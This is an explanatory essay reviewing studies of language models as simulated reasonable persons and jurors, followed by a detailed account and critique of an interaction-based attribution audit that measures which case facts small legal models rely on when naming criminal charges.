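The study also suggests that models favour governments and corporations. They accepted longer detentions than people did, and would let an employer stop a former employee from joining a competitor for 12 months, where people would allow 6. On other questions, the models were less favourable to these institutions than people were, tending to set a lower price for a permit to demonstrate in a city park and to tolerate fewer data breaches at a technology company. Patel and colleagues did not design the questions to detect such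 bias, and they call the finding preliminary.

Their evidence that models match some demographic groups better than others is weaker still. Models' answers were slightly more similar to those of people who were older, white, male or more educated. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity was 0.70 for men and 0.69 for women. People's own answers differed significantly between demographic groups on only three of the 25 questions.

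### What people do and what they should do

A "reasonable" amount could be the usual amount or the right one. The legal scholar Kevin Tobia, who wrote 13 of the Duke questions, had found that people's answers tend to fall between what they consider average and what they consider ideal. Models may not combine the two as people do. Most of their answers for the reasonable number of data breaches per year were zero, which looks like an ideal. Their 5% for safety spending could be an estimate of what car makers spend, while people's 15% could be what they would like car makers to spend. These explanations are guesses, because Patel and colleagues asked the models only for reasonable amounts. Asking for the average and ideal amounts as well would test these explanations.

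Courts have also had to choose between the two meanings. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) traces the reasonable person back to an English case of 1837, which referred to "a man of ordinary prudence". In 1932 the American judge Learned Hand took a different view. He held the owners of tugboats liable when the tugs had no working radios and missed a storm warning, even though few tugs carried radios at the time. Hand wrote that what people commonly do is usually what is reasonable, but "strictly it is never its measure", because a whole industry can be careless.

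Lawyers also remember Hand for a formula that compares the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving the precaution out is negligent if:

B < P × L

Suppose a wet floor creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fall that would cost $20,000, and a sign would prevent it. The expected loss is $20, so under the formula Dana is negligent if she leaves out a sign that would cost her less than $20. The formula doesn't include how many other shopkeepers use signs.

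Ordinary people seem to care more about what the other shopkeepers do. The law professor Christopher Jaeger gave 99 people accident stories in which someone failed to take a precaution. He varied whether the precaution was cheap or expensive and whether 90% or 10% of people took it. Arbel repeated the experiment on seven models, with and without an instruction to play a particular person, such as a 61-year-old homeowner called Mary Alvarez. The table shows how many points each change added to the negligence rating, on a 21-point scale.

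| | Precaution is common | Precaution is cheap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 5.0 | 1.1 (not significant) |
| Models playing a person | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| Models with no role | 8.5 | 6.8 |

Arbel counts a model as aligned with people if its ratings move in the same direction as theirs. The models did well by that test. When they played a person, all except Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more weight to custom than to cost. But the effects were larger in the models than in people, about twice as large for custom and about four times as large for cost.

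When given no role, which is how most people use a chatbot, the models gave cost nearly as much weight as custom. This is closer to what textbooks teach than to how juries decide. Arbel suggests that the models may have learned from legal writing that cost should matter, or that Jaeger's experiment was too small to detect a real effect of cost on people.

Models can even shift in the same direction as people between two versions of a case and still give the opposite answer. Arbel also repeated an experiment by the law professor Roseanna Sommers, in which a customer buys something mainly to earn reward points and a shop clerk lies to him, either about what the product is or about whether it earns points. People and models agreed that the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet both saw more consent in that version. But people leaned towards saying that he had consented, with an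 average agreement of 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, while models leaned towards saying that he had not, with an average of 2.4.

Arbel proposes that judges use models as they use dictionaries, to check their own guesses about what ordinary people think. Judges could depart from the result but would have to justify doing so. For this purpose, a model has to get the level right as well as the direction, because a judge needs to know whether people would find consent, not just whether they would find more of it than in another case.

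Jurors who treat common practice as decisive depart from Hand's ruling. A lawyer preparing for trial would want a model to predict that, but a shopkeeper who asks whether she needs a sign would be better served by a model that tells her what the law requires.

### Models on a jury

Jurors in a criminal trial can use common sense to decide whom to believe, but they must ignore the defendant's race and acquit if they have a reasonable doubt. A model should therefore agree with real jurors where they use common sense, but not where they are swayed by race or convict despite a reasonable doubt.

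In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) repeated a mock-jury experiment that Fraser and colleagues published in 2023. Each juror read an eight-page transcript of a sexual-assault trial. Versions of the transcript differed in the defendant's race (Black or White), his job (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five), and the time between the event and the report (5, 20 or 35 years). GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged all 24 versions 32 times.

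| Change | Effect on people | Effect on models' odds of convicting | Can the law take it into account? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White defendant, not Black | More convictions | 1.6 times | No |
| Dentist, not landscaper | No robust effect | 1.25 times | No |
| Five accusers, not one | More convictions | 18 times | Depends on the court and the purpose |
| Report after 5 years, not 35 | No robust effect | 1.6 times | Yes, when judging how reliable a memory is |

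The figure of 18 is a ratio of odds (convictions divided by acquittals), so it does not mean that a conviction was 18 times as likely. Given the models' overall conviction rate of 21%, it implies that they convicted in roughly 3% of runs with one accuser and 39% with five.

Sun and colleagues call it a logical fallacy to infer guilt from the other accusations. That seems too strong, because a man whom five people independently accuse is more likely to be guilty than a man with one accuser. Courts often restrict evidence of other accusations because jurors might convict a man for being a bad person, or for something he is not on trial for. US federal rules make an exception for sexual assault, so the models' reaction to the extra accusers could be proper in some courts but not others. Their bias against White defendants is wrong in any court, even though people shared it.

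The models followed the standard of proof better than people did. On average, they put the probability of guilt at 64%, which leaves plenty of room for reasonable doubt. People put it lower, at 59%, yet convicted more often than the models did, 49% of the time. The models' conviction rate averages over large differences between them, however. The regression results imply that Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never convicted, so the other two models must have convicted in about three runs out of ten.

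The results also depended on how the researchers presented the transcripts. When they showed o1 two transcripts together that differed only in the defendant's job, it rated the landscaper as more likely to be guilty. When they showed one transcript at a time, the models were harsher on the dentist.

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on different cases. Twenty models played jurors with assigned backgrounds and political views in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. Adding the statement left the severity of the verdict unchanged in 68% to 86% of comparisons, depending on the model. Fifteen of the models were slightly harsher on average with the statement. The simulated jurors were generally more lenient towards defendants from backgrounds like their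 own.

Psychologists have reported similar patterns in real jurors, but no people judged these cases, and GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, the statements and the jurors' profiles. A model told to play a liberal is following its role when it votes like one, so its votes are little evidence of how closely its own verdicts would match an ordinary person's.

### Twelve copies of one juror

Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, compared models with individual people. In their first attempts, they asked models to invent a realistic jury pool, but the results included a 102-year-old who was both a marine biologist and a DJ, and Michael Scott, the office manager from the television comedy *The Office*.

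For their main study, Harrington and Stillwell recruited about 1,200 American adults, who read about a robbery trial with two defendants, George and William. George has confessed. Depending on the version, his confession names William, replaces the name with a blank or "the other person", or implicates him only indirectly. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely the confession made them to find William guilty. The researchers then gave three models each participant's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education and asked them to answer as that person.

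| Model | Average size of error | Average error, counting direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 |

US courts partly decide whether prosecutors can use a confession like George's by predicting how jurors will react to it, so predicting real people accurately matters even if they reason badly. Claude often wrote that a confession without William's name was little or no evidence against him. That caution might suit a judge, but a court that relied on Claude's ratings would underestimate how much the confession was likely to harm William.

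Harrington and Stillwell conclude that even GPT-4.1 did worse than people, whose ratings were 2.03 points from the human average. This comparison is unfair to the model, because 2.03 is the error someone would get by already knowing the average and guessing it every time. Using one random participant's rating to predict another's would give an error of about 2.9, assuming the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, and GPT-4.1's error was slightly smaller than that.

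The measure also overstates how well models do, because a model can score well by giving everyone the same answer. GPT-4.1 seems to have come close to this. When the confession named William, it answered 9 for all 46 Black participants, all 33 whose highest qualification was a high-school diploma and all 64 with incomes between $50,000 and $74,999. Since groups defined by race, education and income all got the same number, it seems more likely that the model answered 9 for nearly everybody than that it was treating identity as a script, which is Harrington and Stillwell's explanation. They noticed something similar in Claude, which sometimes justified a rating of 2 by mentioning the juror's higher education but gave ratings close to 2 at every level of education.

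Other studies also found that models' answers varied less than people's. In the sexual-assault experiment, the standard deviation of the guilt ratings was between 3 and 12 points for each model and between 22 and 32 for people. In the Duke study, the models' answers were closer together than people's on 13 of the 22 questions for which Patel and colleagues list the spread, and further apart on five. Those figures combine 26 models, so the answers of any single model probably varied less. Asking several models may not add much variation. Patel and colleagues point out that companies train models on overlapping text with similar methods, which could lead them to the same answers.

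One advantage of consistency is that two defendants with identical cases get the same verdict, which human juries can't guarantee. But disagreement among jurors is useful information. Suppose 60% of people would find Dana careless and a model finds her careless every time. The model agrees with the majority, but its answers don't show that the case is close. The chance that twelve people chosen at random would all start out thinking her careless is 0.6¹², or about 0.2%. A lawyer who treated the model's consistency as a forecast would be far too confident.

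Having models play different people does not reliably restore the disagreement. When GPT-4.1 played 1,200 different profiles, it still gave the same rating for many of them. In Arbel's negligence experiment, playing a person brought the effect of cost closer to the human result but moved the effect of custom further away. Harrington and Stillwell report better accuracy from an open model they trained on their participants' answers, though they call this work preliminary. It might be simpler to ask a model what percentage of people would find Dana careless and check its estimate against a survey.

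## How can one measure which facts a verdict rests on?

If Andy and Bob attacked Charlie independently, a model that convicts Andy of assault has given the right verdict, but it may have relied on the wrong facts. In law, the chase and the bite justify the conviction. The model might also have favoured "assault" because the text mentions a shovel and a second injury, which were Bob's doing. Nobody would notice this error until a case in which the other man's acts pointed to the wrong charge.

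Tests that edit a case and compare the two verdicts can miss this. If removing Charlie's death raised the probability of "assault" from 69% to 73%, the model would probably answer "assault" both times. Chen, Huang and colleagues, who published Andy's case, therefore use the probabilities, hiding parts of the case in every possible combination and recording how strongly the model favours the verdict each time. They then calculate how much each phrase and combination of phrases contributes to the verdict, and what share of these contributions legal experts would accept.

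### From one case to 1,024 scores

The researchers first shorten the case to its main facts, and two senior legal experts pick ten informative phrases. In Andy's case these are "morning", "had an argument", "chased", "with an axe", "bit", "slightly injured", "hit", "with a shovel", "injuring" and "death". The rest of the text stays visible throughout. The prompt asks what crime Andy committed and ends with "The specific charge is", so the model has to name a charge without reasoning first.

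The output score measures how strongly the model favours a given charge. For each token of the charge, the researchers take the probability p that the model gives it, assuming the model has already produced the tokens before it. They convert each probability to log-odds and add them up:

Output score = sum of ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) over the tokens of the verdict

For a one-token verdict, a probability of 50% gives a score of 0, 90% gives about 2.2 and 10% gives about −2.2. Each score measures only one verdict. If the word "death" lowers the score for "assault", the model's output is not necessarily more lenient, because the probability of "murder" may have risen.

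Each of the ten phrases can be visible or hidden, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the case. The model processes every version, and the researchers record the output score for the same verdict each time.

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. To hide a phrase without deleting it, the researchers replace its embeddings with fixed baseline values that are supposed to carry no information about the phrase.

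Good baseline values are hard to find. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, showed that a poor baseline can leave traces of the hidden input or add misleading information. They proved that in a simple function where several inputs have one joint effect, wrong baselines for m of the inputs can make that effect look like up to 2^m separate effects. They instead learn the baseline values that give the simplest explanation. On two sets of images, this worked better than using zeros, averages or blurring. Chen, Huang and colleagues train their baselines in the same way.

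### Splitting a score into interactions

The calculation is easier to follow with two phrases than with ten. Suppose that only "bit" and "death" can be hidden, and that a model gives these invented scores for "assault":

| Visible phrases | Output score | Probability, if the verdict is one token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 50% |
| "bit" | 1.0 | 73% |
| "death" | −0.4 | 40% |
| Both | 0.8 | 69% |

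On its own, "bit" adds 1.0 to the score and "death" takes away 0.4. If the two effects simply added up, the score with both phrases visible would be 0.6. It is actually 0.8, so the combination must contribute another 0.2. The three interactions are therefore 1.0 for "bit", −0.4 for "death" and 0.2 for the pair. (A single phrase counts as an interaction too.)

These are AND interactions, which take effect only when every phrase in the group is visible. Game theorists call the same quantity the Harsanyi dividend, after John Harsanyi, who used it in 1963 to analyse bargaining among several players.

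An OR interaction describes cases where one phrase is enough and a second adds nothing. It takes effect when at least one phrase in the group is visible. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, give the example of a review that calls a film "boring and disappointing", where either word could be enough for a model to classify the review as negative.

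To use both kinds, the researchers split each output score into an AND part and an OR part. Let v(T) be the score when only the phrases in the set T are visible, and let N be the set of all ten phrases:

v(T) = A(T) + O(T)

AND interaction of S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × A(T)

OR interaction of S = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × O(N without T)

Both sums run over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself, and |S| is the number of phrases in S. With AND interactions only, the formula gives 0.8 − 1.0 − (−0.4) + 0 = 0.2 for the pair in the example, as before.

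A matching theorem shows that the interactions reproduce all 1,024 scores exactly. The score for any version of the case equals the score with all ten phrases hidden, plus every AND interaction whose phrases are all visible and every OR interaction with at least one visible phrase.

The proof starts with the sum of the AND interactions of all the groups inside T, with each interaction replaced by its formula. In this sum, the value A(L) for a smaller set L appears once for every group that contains L and fits inside T, and its sign alternates with the size of the group. If T has k more phrases than L, the signs add up to (1 − 1)^k, which is zero. The terms for every smaller set therefore cancel, and only A(T) remains. The proof for OR interactions is the same with "visible" and "hidden" swapped.

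The theorem would hold for any 1,024 numbers, including random ones, so an exact match is no evidence that the model combines the phrases in this way. Chen, Huang and colleagues say only that the theorem "partially guarantees" this reading. The better argument for this reading is that a small number of interactions may be enough.

### Finding the simplest explanation

One can divide a score between its AND and OR parts in many ways. Suppose a model's score is 1 when "chased", "bit" or both are visible, and 0 when neither is. AND interactions alone can describe this as 1 for "chased", 1 for "bit" and −1 for the pair, but a single OR interaction of 1 describes it more simply.

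Chen, Huang and colleagues search for the simplest description by giving each part half of the score and then adjusting the split by a number γ(T), chosen separately for each version of the case:

A(T) = ½v(T) + γ(T)

O(T) = ½v(T) − γ(T)

A computer chooses the values of γ that make the total strength of the interactions as small as possible. An interaction's strength is its absolute value, so −0.4 has a strength of 0.4. In the example with "chased" and "bit", the AND description has a total strength of 3 and the OR description has 1, so the computer would choose OR. The researchers then discard interactions whose strength is below a small threshold.

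Theory gives some reason to expect a short list. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, proved that relatively few AND interactions matter if a network meets three conditions. Very large groups of inputs must have no joint effect, the average score must rise as more of the input becomes visible, and the score must not fall too sharply when part of the input is hidden. They also tested three language models on 1,000 sentences, hiding up to ten words in each. Depending on the model, an average of 29 to 51 of the 1,024 possible interactions were strong enough to count. The second condition held for 85% to 90% of the sentences.

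If a few dozen interactions closely reproduce 1,024 scores, they describe a real regularity in the model's behaviour, even if its internal calculations look quite different. But weak interactions can add up. In another of the legal cases, where Andy punches Bob and Bob falls into a coma, the 50 strongest interactions in SaulLM, a small legal model, had an average strength of 0.078, and the other 1,998 averaged 0.005. The totals are 3.9 and about 10, so the top 50 had less than a third of the total strength. The weak interactions may largely cancel out in any one score, but a measure that ignores them leaves out a lot of the model's behaviour.

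Interactions among many phrases are also harder to measure. Chen, Lou and colleagues show that if every score contains random noise, the variance of the measured interaction doubles with each phrase added to the group. For a group of ten, the typical error is 32 times the error in a single score. An apparent interaction between two phrases is therefore more reliable than one among eight.

### Which interactions are legally proper?

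The calculation shows which phrases affect the score, but only a lawyer can judge which ones should affect it. Sixteen legal experts and volunteers sorted the phrases into three groups for each defendant and settled disagreements by majority vote. Three of the sixteen had been criminal trial judges for more than eight years, and others were still students.

| Label | Meaning | Phrases when judging Andy |
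| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant | A direct reason for the verdict | "chased", "with an axe", "bit", "slightly injured" |
| Irrelevant | Background that is not a direct reason | "morning", "had an argument" |
| Forbidden | A serious fact that must not count against this defendant | "hit", "with a shovel", "injuring", "death" |

The labels depend on the defendant. If the model were judging Bob, "death" would be relevant and "bit" would be forbidden. "Irrelevant" also means something different here than in the law of evidence, where the argument could help to prove intention.

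The researchers chose simple cases and avoided points on which countries' laws differ, so the experts mostly agreed. All sixteen called "with a shovel" forbidden, and fifteen said the same of "death". Three thought "hit" was relevant to Andy, and three thought the argument was relevant to him.

The labels then determine how much of each interaction counts as reliable, meaning legally proper. An AND interaction counts in full if it includes at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones; otherwise it does not count. An OR interaction counts in proportion to the number of relevant phrases it contains.

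| Phrases in the interaction | Reliable share if AND | Reliable share if OR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "bit" and "slightly injured" | All | All |
| "bit" and "morning" | All | Half |
| "bit" and "death" | None | Half |
| "morning" and "had an argument" | None | None |

The rule for AND interactions is lenient towards irrelevant phrases, though a single forbidden phrase makes the whole interaction unreliable. In a robbery case, the rule counts an interaction between the victim's occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings" as fully reliable, because "belongings" is relevant. But this interaction has an effect only when the occupation is visible, so it is hardly legally proper.

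Two measures summarise the result:

Reliable ratio = strength that counts as reliable ÷ total strength

Cancellation = 1 − (|sum of AND interactions| + |sum of OR interactions|) ÷ total strength

Both range from 0 to 1. In the two-phrase example, the total strength is 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.6. Only the interaction for "bit" is reliable, because the other two include "death", so the reliable ratio is 1.0 ÷ 1.6 = 0.625. The interactions add up to 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8, so cancellation is 1 − 0.8 ÷ 1.6 = 0.5, which means that half of the total strength cancels out.

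The reliable ratio ignores the direction of an effect. In the example, "death" lowers the score for "assault", but it reduces the ratio as much as if it had raised the score. This makes sense for a measure of what the model relies on, but it means a low ratio is not evidence that the model is too harsh on Andy.

Cancellation is harder to interpret, because a model could have a high value when it correctly weighs facts that point in opposite directions, as a good judge does. If Andy had bitten Charlie to escape being strangled, the bite should raise the score for "assault" and the strangling should lower it. Chen, Huang and colleagues, however, treat high cancellation as a sign that the model's judgment is ambiguous.

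The reliable ratio also depends on how the search divides the scores between AND and OR. The two-phrase example has another description that uses only OR interactions:

| | AND only | OR only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "bit" | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| "death" | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| "bit" and "death" together | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total strength | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Reliable ratio | 0.625 | 0.8125 |
| Cancellation | 0.5 | 0.5 |

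Both descriptions reproduce all four scores, and no other description has a lower total strength, so the search has no basis for choosing between them. Yet the OR description makes the model appear to follow the law considerably more closely. Two-thirds of the difference arises because the OR description gives "bit" a larger effect. The rest comes from the labelling rules, which count half of an OR interaction between "bit" and "death" as reliable but none of an AND interaction between them.

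Something similar can happen with real models. Chen, Lou and colleagues ran the search twice on the same sentence and model (BERT, an early language model), changing only the starting values of γ. Of the 100 strongest interactions from each run, only 21% were the same. They propose analysing several models together and favouring the interactions those models share, but the legal audit uses the simpler search on one model at a time. Two different lists could still have similar reliable ratios. The obvious check is to repeat the search from several starting points and publish the range of results.

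### Why not give each phrase a single score?

Attribution methods explain a model's output by giving each input, such as a phrase, one number for its importance. Many use the Shapley value, which is the average change in the model's score when a phrase is revealed, taken over every order in which the phrases could be revealed.

In the two-phrase example, revealing "bit" first adds 1.0 and revealing it after "death" adds 1.2, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.1. The Shapley value of "death" is −0.3. Ren, Zhou and colleagues explain that a phrase's Shapley value is its own AND interaction plus an equal share of every larger interaction that includes it, so "bit" and "death" each get half of the 0.2 from their combination.

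This sharing can hide an influence completely. Suppose the score with both phrases visible were 1.4 instead of 0.8. Charlie's death would then lower the score by 0.4 when the bite is hidden and raise it by 0.4 when the bite is visible. Its Shapley value would be zero, as if it had no effect on the score. The interactions would be −0.4 for "death" and 0.8 for the pair, so the bite would count more toward "assault" when someone has died, which is the kind of error an audit of Andy's case should find.

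Explanations that include interactions between inputs also predict a model's behaviour better than those that score each input separately. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds on film reviews, question answering and image captions. The explanations with interactions reproduced the models' outputs on partly hidden inputs about 15% to 25% more faithfully. However, a lawyer can take in ten single scores more easily than fifty interactions, and single scores may be enough to check for an obvious problem, such as a strong dependence on the victim's occupation.

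A program can also pick out the passages that led to a model's prediction. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), lawyers reviewed such passages for cases at the European Court of Human Rights. One expert found that the passages usually neither supported the predicted violation nor were enough to establish it. Many cut off key facts in mid-sentence. The passages another expert chose by hand were fewer and longer, and kept the order of events.

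Chen, Huang and colleagues avoid broken snippets because people choose the phrases beforehand. But the method can't isolate the influence of a phrase that nobody chose. In Andy's case, the statement that Andy and Bob "deceived Charlie" is not among the ten phrases, so it appears in all 1,024 versions. It is also the only evidence that the two men had a common plan. If the model took it to mean that they attacked Charlie together, the audit would show that the verdict depends on "death" but not why.

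### Cost and access

Each extra phrase doubles the number of versions. Analysing one verdict in one case takes 1,024 runs of the model with ten phrases and more than a million with twenty. For this reason, *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, a June 2026 study that uses the same type of interaction, still analyses only selected words. A full case file, with hundreds of facts, would need far too many runs unless the researcher treats whole sentences or paragraphs as single phrases.

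Newer methods avoid trying every combination of inputs. Butler and colleagues report that an earlier method, *SPEX* (2025), needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions of up to five inputs among 100, and that their own needs about a tenth as many. Their method tests a random sample of combinations, trains a simpler program to predict the results and extracts the interactions from that program. But both methods define an interaction by whether an odd or even number of its inputs is hidden. This is much harder for a lawyer to label than AND or OR, so an auditor would have to convert the results first.

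The method also needs access to the model's token probabilities, to calculate the output score, and to its embeddings, to hide phrases. Someone using an ordinary chatbot has neither. The company that built the model could run the audit, and so could anyone with a copy of the model's weights. If hidden words were replaced with a mask token, as in *SPEX*, the auditor wouldn't have to change the embeddings but would still need the probabilities. An outsider could estimate those by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. But at 100 answers per version, one verdict on Andy would take 102,400 answers, and the estimates would still be poor for versions in which the model almost never output "assault".

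## What did the audit find in assault cases, and how far can it be trusted?

Chen, Huang and colleagues audited only cases in which the models had named the right charge, but more than half of the total interaction strength still came from phrases or combinations of phrases that their experts considered legally improper. In Andy's case, "death" and "with a shovel" each changed one model's output score more than the bite did, although both phrases describe what Bob did.

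The numbers are a believable measure of how a score changes when researchers hide parts of a case, but it is much less clear that they show how a model reasons about a case it can read in full.

### The models and the cases

All four models are small by current standards, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-14B-Base is a general-purpose model that has not been trained to follow instructions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was trained on the written reasoning of a much larger model. The other two are legal models, SaulLM-7B-Instruct for English and BAI-Law-13B for Chinese.

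The cases came from five collections, 100 from each. The general-purpose models judged cases from all five, while SaulLM judged only the English ones and BAI-Law only the Chinese ones. That makes 1,500 audits, each with 1,024 versions of a case.

Only one collection, CAIL2018, is designed for the task in Andy's case, naming a defendant's charge. LeCaRD (for finding similar cases) and LEVEN (for detecting events) also contain Chinese criminal cases, so the same question makes sense for them. The two English collections are a poor fit. One contains European Court of Human Rights cases about whether a state violated someone's rights. The other, from the LegalBench benchmark, contains posts by people seeking legal help, and the task is to identify whether a post raises a criminal law issue. Averages over these two collections are weak evidence of how a model attributes liability to a defendant.

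Chen and colleagues kept only correctly judged cases because they were looking for right answers reached for the wrong reasons. Their results therefore can't show whether a low reliable ratio makes a wrong verdict more likely, which is what a court would most want to know.

### Short patterns and cancellation

Most of the interaction strength came from single phrases or small groups of phrases. Chen and colleagues compare this to a "bag of words" model, whose output depends on which words occur but not on how they fit together. They also think it challenges the view that language models can reason in long chains of steps.

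The experiment supports neither claim well. The prompt asked for the charge in one word, so no model had a chance to reason in steps, not even the DeepSeek model that had learned to. The cases were also simple, and one or two facts are often enough to decide a simple case. For example, biting someone in a quarrel is an assault regardless of the other facts.

The names "Andy" and "Bob" are another problem because they are not among the ten phrases, so they stay visible in every version. When the researchers reveal "bit", it appears in a sentence about Andy, and its effect may depend on the model identifying Andy as the biter. A bag-of-words model could not make that connection, but the audit would still record the effect as that of a single phrase.

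Cancellation was high almost everywhere. A value of 78% means the phrases together moved the score by no more than 22% of their total strength.

| Collection | Qwen | DeepSeek | Legal model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAIL2018 | 78% | 82% | 63% (BAI-Law) |
| LeCaRD | 79% | 66% | 85% (BAI-Law) |
| LEVEN | 78% | 78% | 84% (BAI-Law) |
| LegalBench | 75% | 83% | 77% (SaulLM) |
| European Court of Human Rights | 98% | 96% | 30% (SaulLM) |

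Chen and colleagues summarise this as more than 60%, which is true of 14 of the 15 values. They add that more reliable large models typically have lower cancellation, but they tested no model above 14 billion parameters, and the smallest model has the lowest value in the table. They don't explain why SaulLM differs so much from the other two on the human-rights cases.

### Andy's case, phrase by phrase

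SaulLM's verdict on Andy was "assault", and BAI-Law's was the Chinese charge of "intentional injury". The table shows the effects that Chen and colleagues single out in their discussion.

| Phrase | Whose act or result | SaulLM | BAI-Law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "slightly injured" | Andy's | +0.47 | +0.33 |
| "bit" | Andy's | +0.33 | +0.17 |
| "bit" or "slightly injured" | Andy's | +0.10 | +0.06 |
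| "with a shovel" | Bob's | +0.93 | |
| "injuring" | Bob's | +0.19 | |
| "death" | Bob's | −1.04 | −0.43 |
| **Reliable ratio** | | **41.5%** | **44.5%** |

If the verdict is one token, an effect of +0.93 multiplies its odds by about 2.5, and an effect of −1.04 cuts them to about a third. These are large effects for facts that should not affect the verdict. But they have opposite signs, so the three phrases about Bob add up to only +0.08, which would raise the odds by 8%. The reliable ratio adds the sizes of the effects regardless of sign, so the three phrases count as 2.16 units of improper influence.

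The total influence of Bob's acts also includes the effects of the word "hit" and of every combination that contains one of the four forbidden phrases. Chen and colleagues could calculate it from two of their 1,024 scores by comparing the full case with the version that hides only those four phrases. They don't report this difference, although it would show how much Bob's acts affected the verdict on Andy.

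They conclude that SaulLM tends to memorise which charges appear with sensitive words, such as weapons, and does not work out who did what. The negative effect of "death" can be explained more charitably. When someone dies, the charge is more often homicide than assault, so a model trained on many cases will learn to treat a death as evidence against "assault". That rule works well in a case with one defendant but not for Andy, because if Andy acted independently, Charlie's death is not evidence of which crime Andy committed.

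One of the paper's other cases suggests that BAI-Law was following such a rule. In that case, Andy kills Bob by repeatedly punching him in the head. The death lowered BAI-Law's score for "intentional injury" by 0.39, almost the same as the 0.43 in the two-attacker case. If the model had tracked who killed whom, the two deaths would probably have affected its score differently, though two cases with different wording don't prove this. Oddly, the ratio counts nearly the same reaction as proper in one case and improper in the other.

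A third example is harder to excuse because the improper fact has nothing to do with choosing between similar charges. Andy steals Bob's belongings, and Bob stabs Andy in a quarrel about the theft. The stabbing raised BAI-Law's score for convicting Andy of theft by 0.30, about a third as much as the word "stolen" did.

To test whether a model separates the two attackers, a researcher could keep the text the same and ask what crime Andy committed, then what crime Bob committed, each time measuring how much "death" raises the score for "murder". The effect should be large for Bob and close to zero for Andy.

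The 41.5% and 44.5% are not a fair comparison between the two models because they were given different texts. SaulLM was given an English translation with three distinct names. BAI-Law was given the Chinese text, in which Andy and Charlie share the surname Han and have nearly identical placeholder names, which made the attacker and victim harder to tell apart. Only the Chinese text establishes that the bite was serious enough to count as the crime of intentional injury, because it describes Charlie's injury as *qingshang*, the forensic grade of "minor injury".

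### Anger and a single punch

The next case has only one attacker. Andy insults Bob, tempers rise and they begin to fight. Andy throws a punch and Bob falls into a coma. Chen and colleagues added emotional words to cases like this to see whether the words would affect the score. The experts labelled all of them irrelevant.

SaulLM's output was again "assault". "Threw a punch" added 0.79 to the score, while "dissatisfaction" added 0.30 and "anger" 0.07. The mood had less effect on BAI-Law's score, where "suddenly became tense" added 0.08 and "anger" 0.03, compared with 0.34 for the punch. The two models' reliable ratios were nearly identical, at 76.9% and 77.0%.

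Chen and colleagues call the emotional words unreliable because the words explain the crime but are not the direct reason for the verdict. This standard is stricter than the law, since a court could use anger as evidence of intention, and an effect of 0.07 seems modest for such evidence. "Dissatisfaction" is weaker evidence of intention but had a larger effect.

Emotion matters even more when the victim dies. In another case, Andy rushes to a van in a fury and kills Bob with a kitchen knife. SaulLM answered "first-degree murder", and the combination of "rushed" and "anger" lowered its score for that verdict by 0.18. Many American states reserve first-degree murder mainly for planned killings, so a defence lawyer would also cite Andy's sudden rage as a sign that he had probably not planned the attack. The audit still counts this interaction as unreliable.

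The experts also disagreed about emotion. The word "anger" appears twice in the punch case, and three of the sixteen experts thought the second use, in the sentence about the punch itself, was relevant. The majority vote gave that phrase a weight of zero, so the final figures don't reflect this disagreement. Chen and colleagues could have included it by using a weight of 3/16.

### The judge and the volunteer

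The robbery case comes closest to showing that an irrelevant fact changed a verdict. Andy is the victim this time. Two men follow him home from work on a dark road, hold a knife and take his belongings. Chen and colleagues changed only Andy's occupation and asked each legal model what crime the men had committed.

| Andy's occupation | SaulLM | BAI-Law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge | Robbery | Robbery |
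| Lawyer | Robbery | Robbery |
| Policeman | Robbery | Robbery |
| Volunteer | Not mentioned | Robbery |
| Programmer | Not mentioned | Robbery |

A victim's job has no bearing on whether this was a robbery, so SaulLM fails the test of invariance. The prompt ends with "The specific charge is", and SaulLM seems to have treated this as a request to find a charge in the text. The text doesn't mention one, which would explain the answer "Not mentioned". That is a worrying mistake for a legal model, but the answer doesn't imply that robbing a volunteer is lawful.

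Chen and colleagues see considerable occupation bias because the model answered "robbery" only for the three law-related jobs. But if three "robbery" answers were spread at random among the five jobs, they would fall on exactly those three one time in ten. The researchers would need many more jobs and cases to show that the model favors victims who work in the law.

They also say that interactions containing the occupation were important in changing the verdict, which looks plausible for the volunteer but doesn't fit the programmer. The combination of occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings" added 0.22 to the score for "robbery" when Andy was a judge and only 0.06 when he was a volunteer. When he was a programmer, the combination also added 0.22, and the occupation alone added 0.20, compared with 0.19 for the judge, but SaulLM still answered "Not mentioned".

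The reason may be a change in the score of an answer that the audit didn't analyse. To keep the comparison fair, Chen and colleagues always measured the score for "robbery", even when the model had answered something else. The model chooses the highest-scoring answer, so the word "programmer" could have raised the score for "Not mentioned" above the score for "robbery" without changing the latter. Explaining a change of verdict requires analysing the interactions for both answers.

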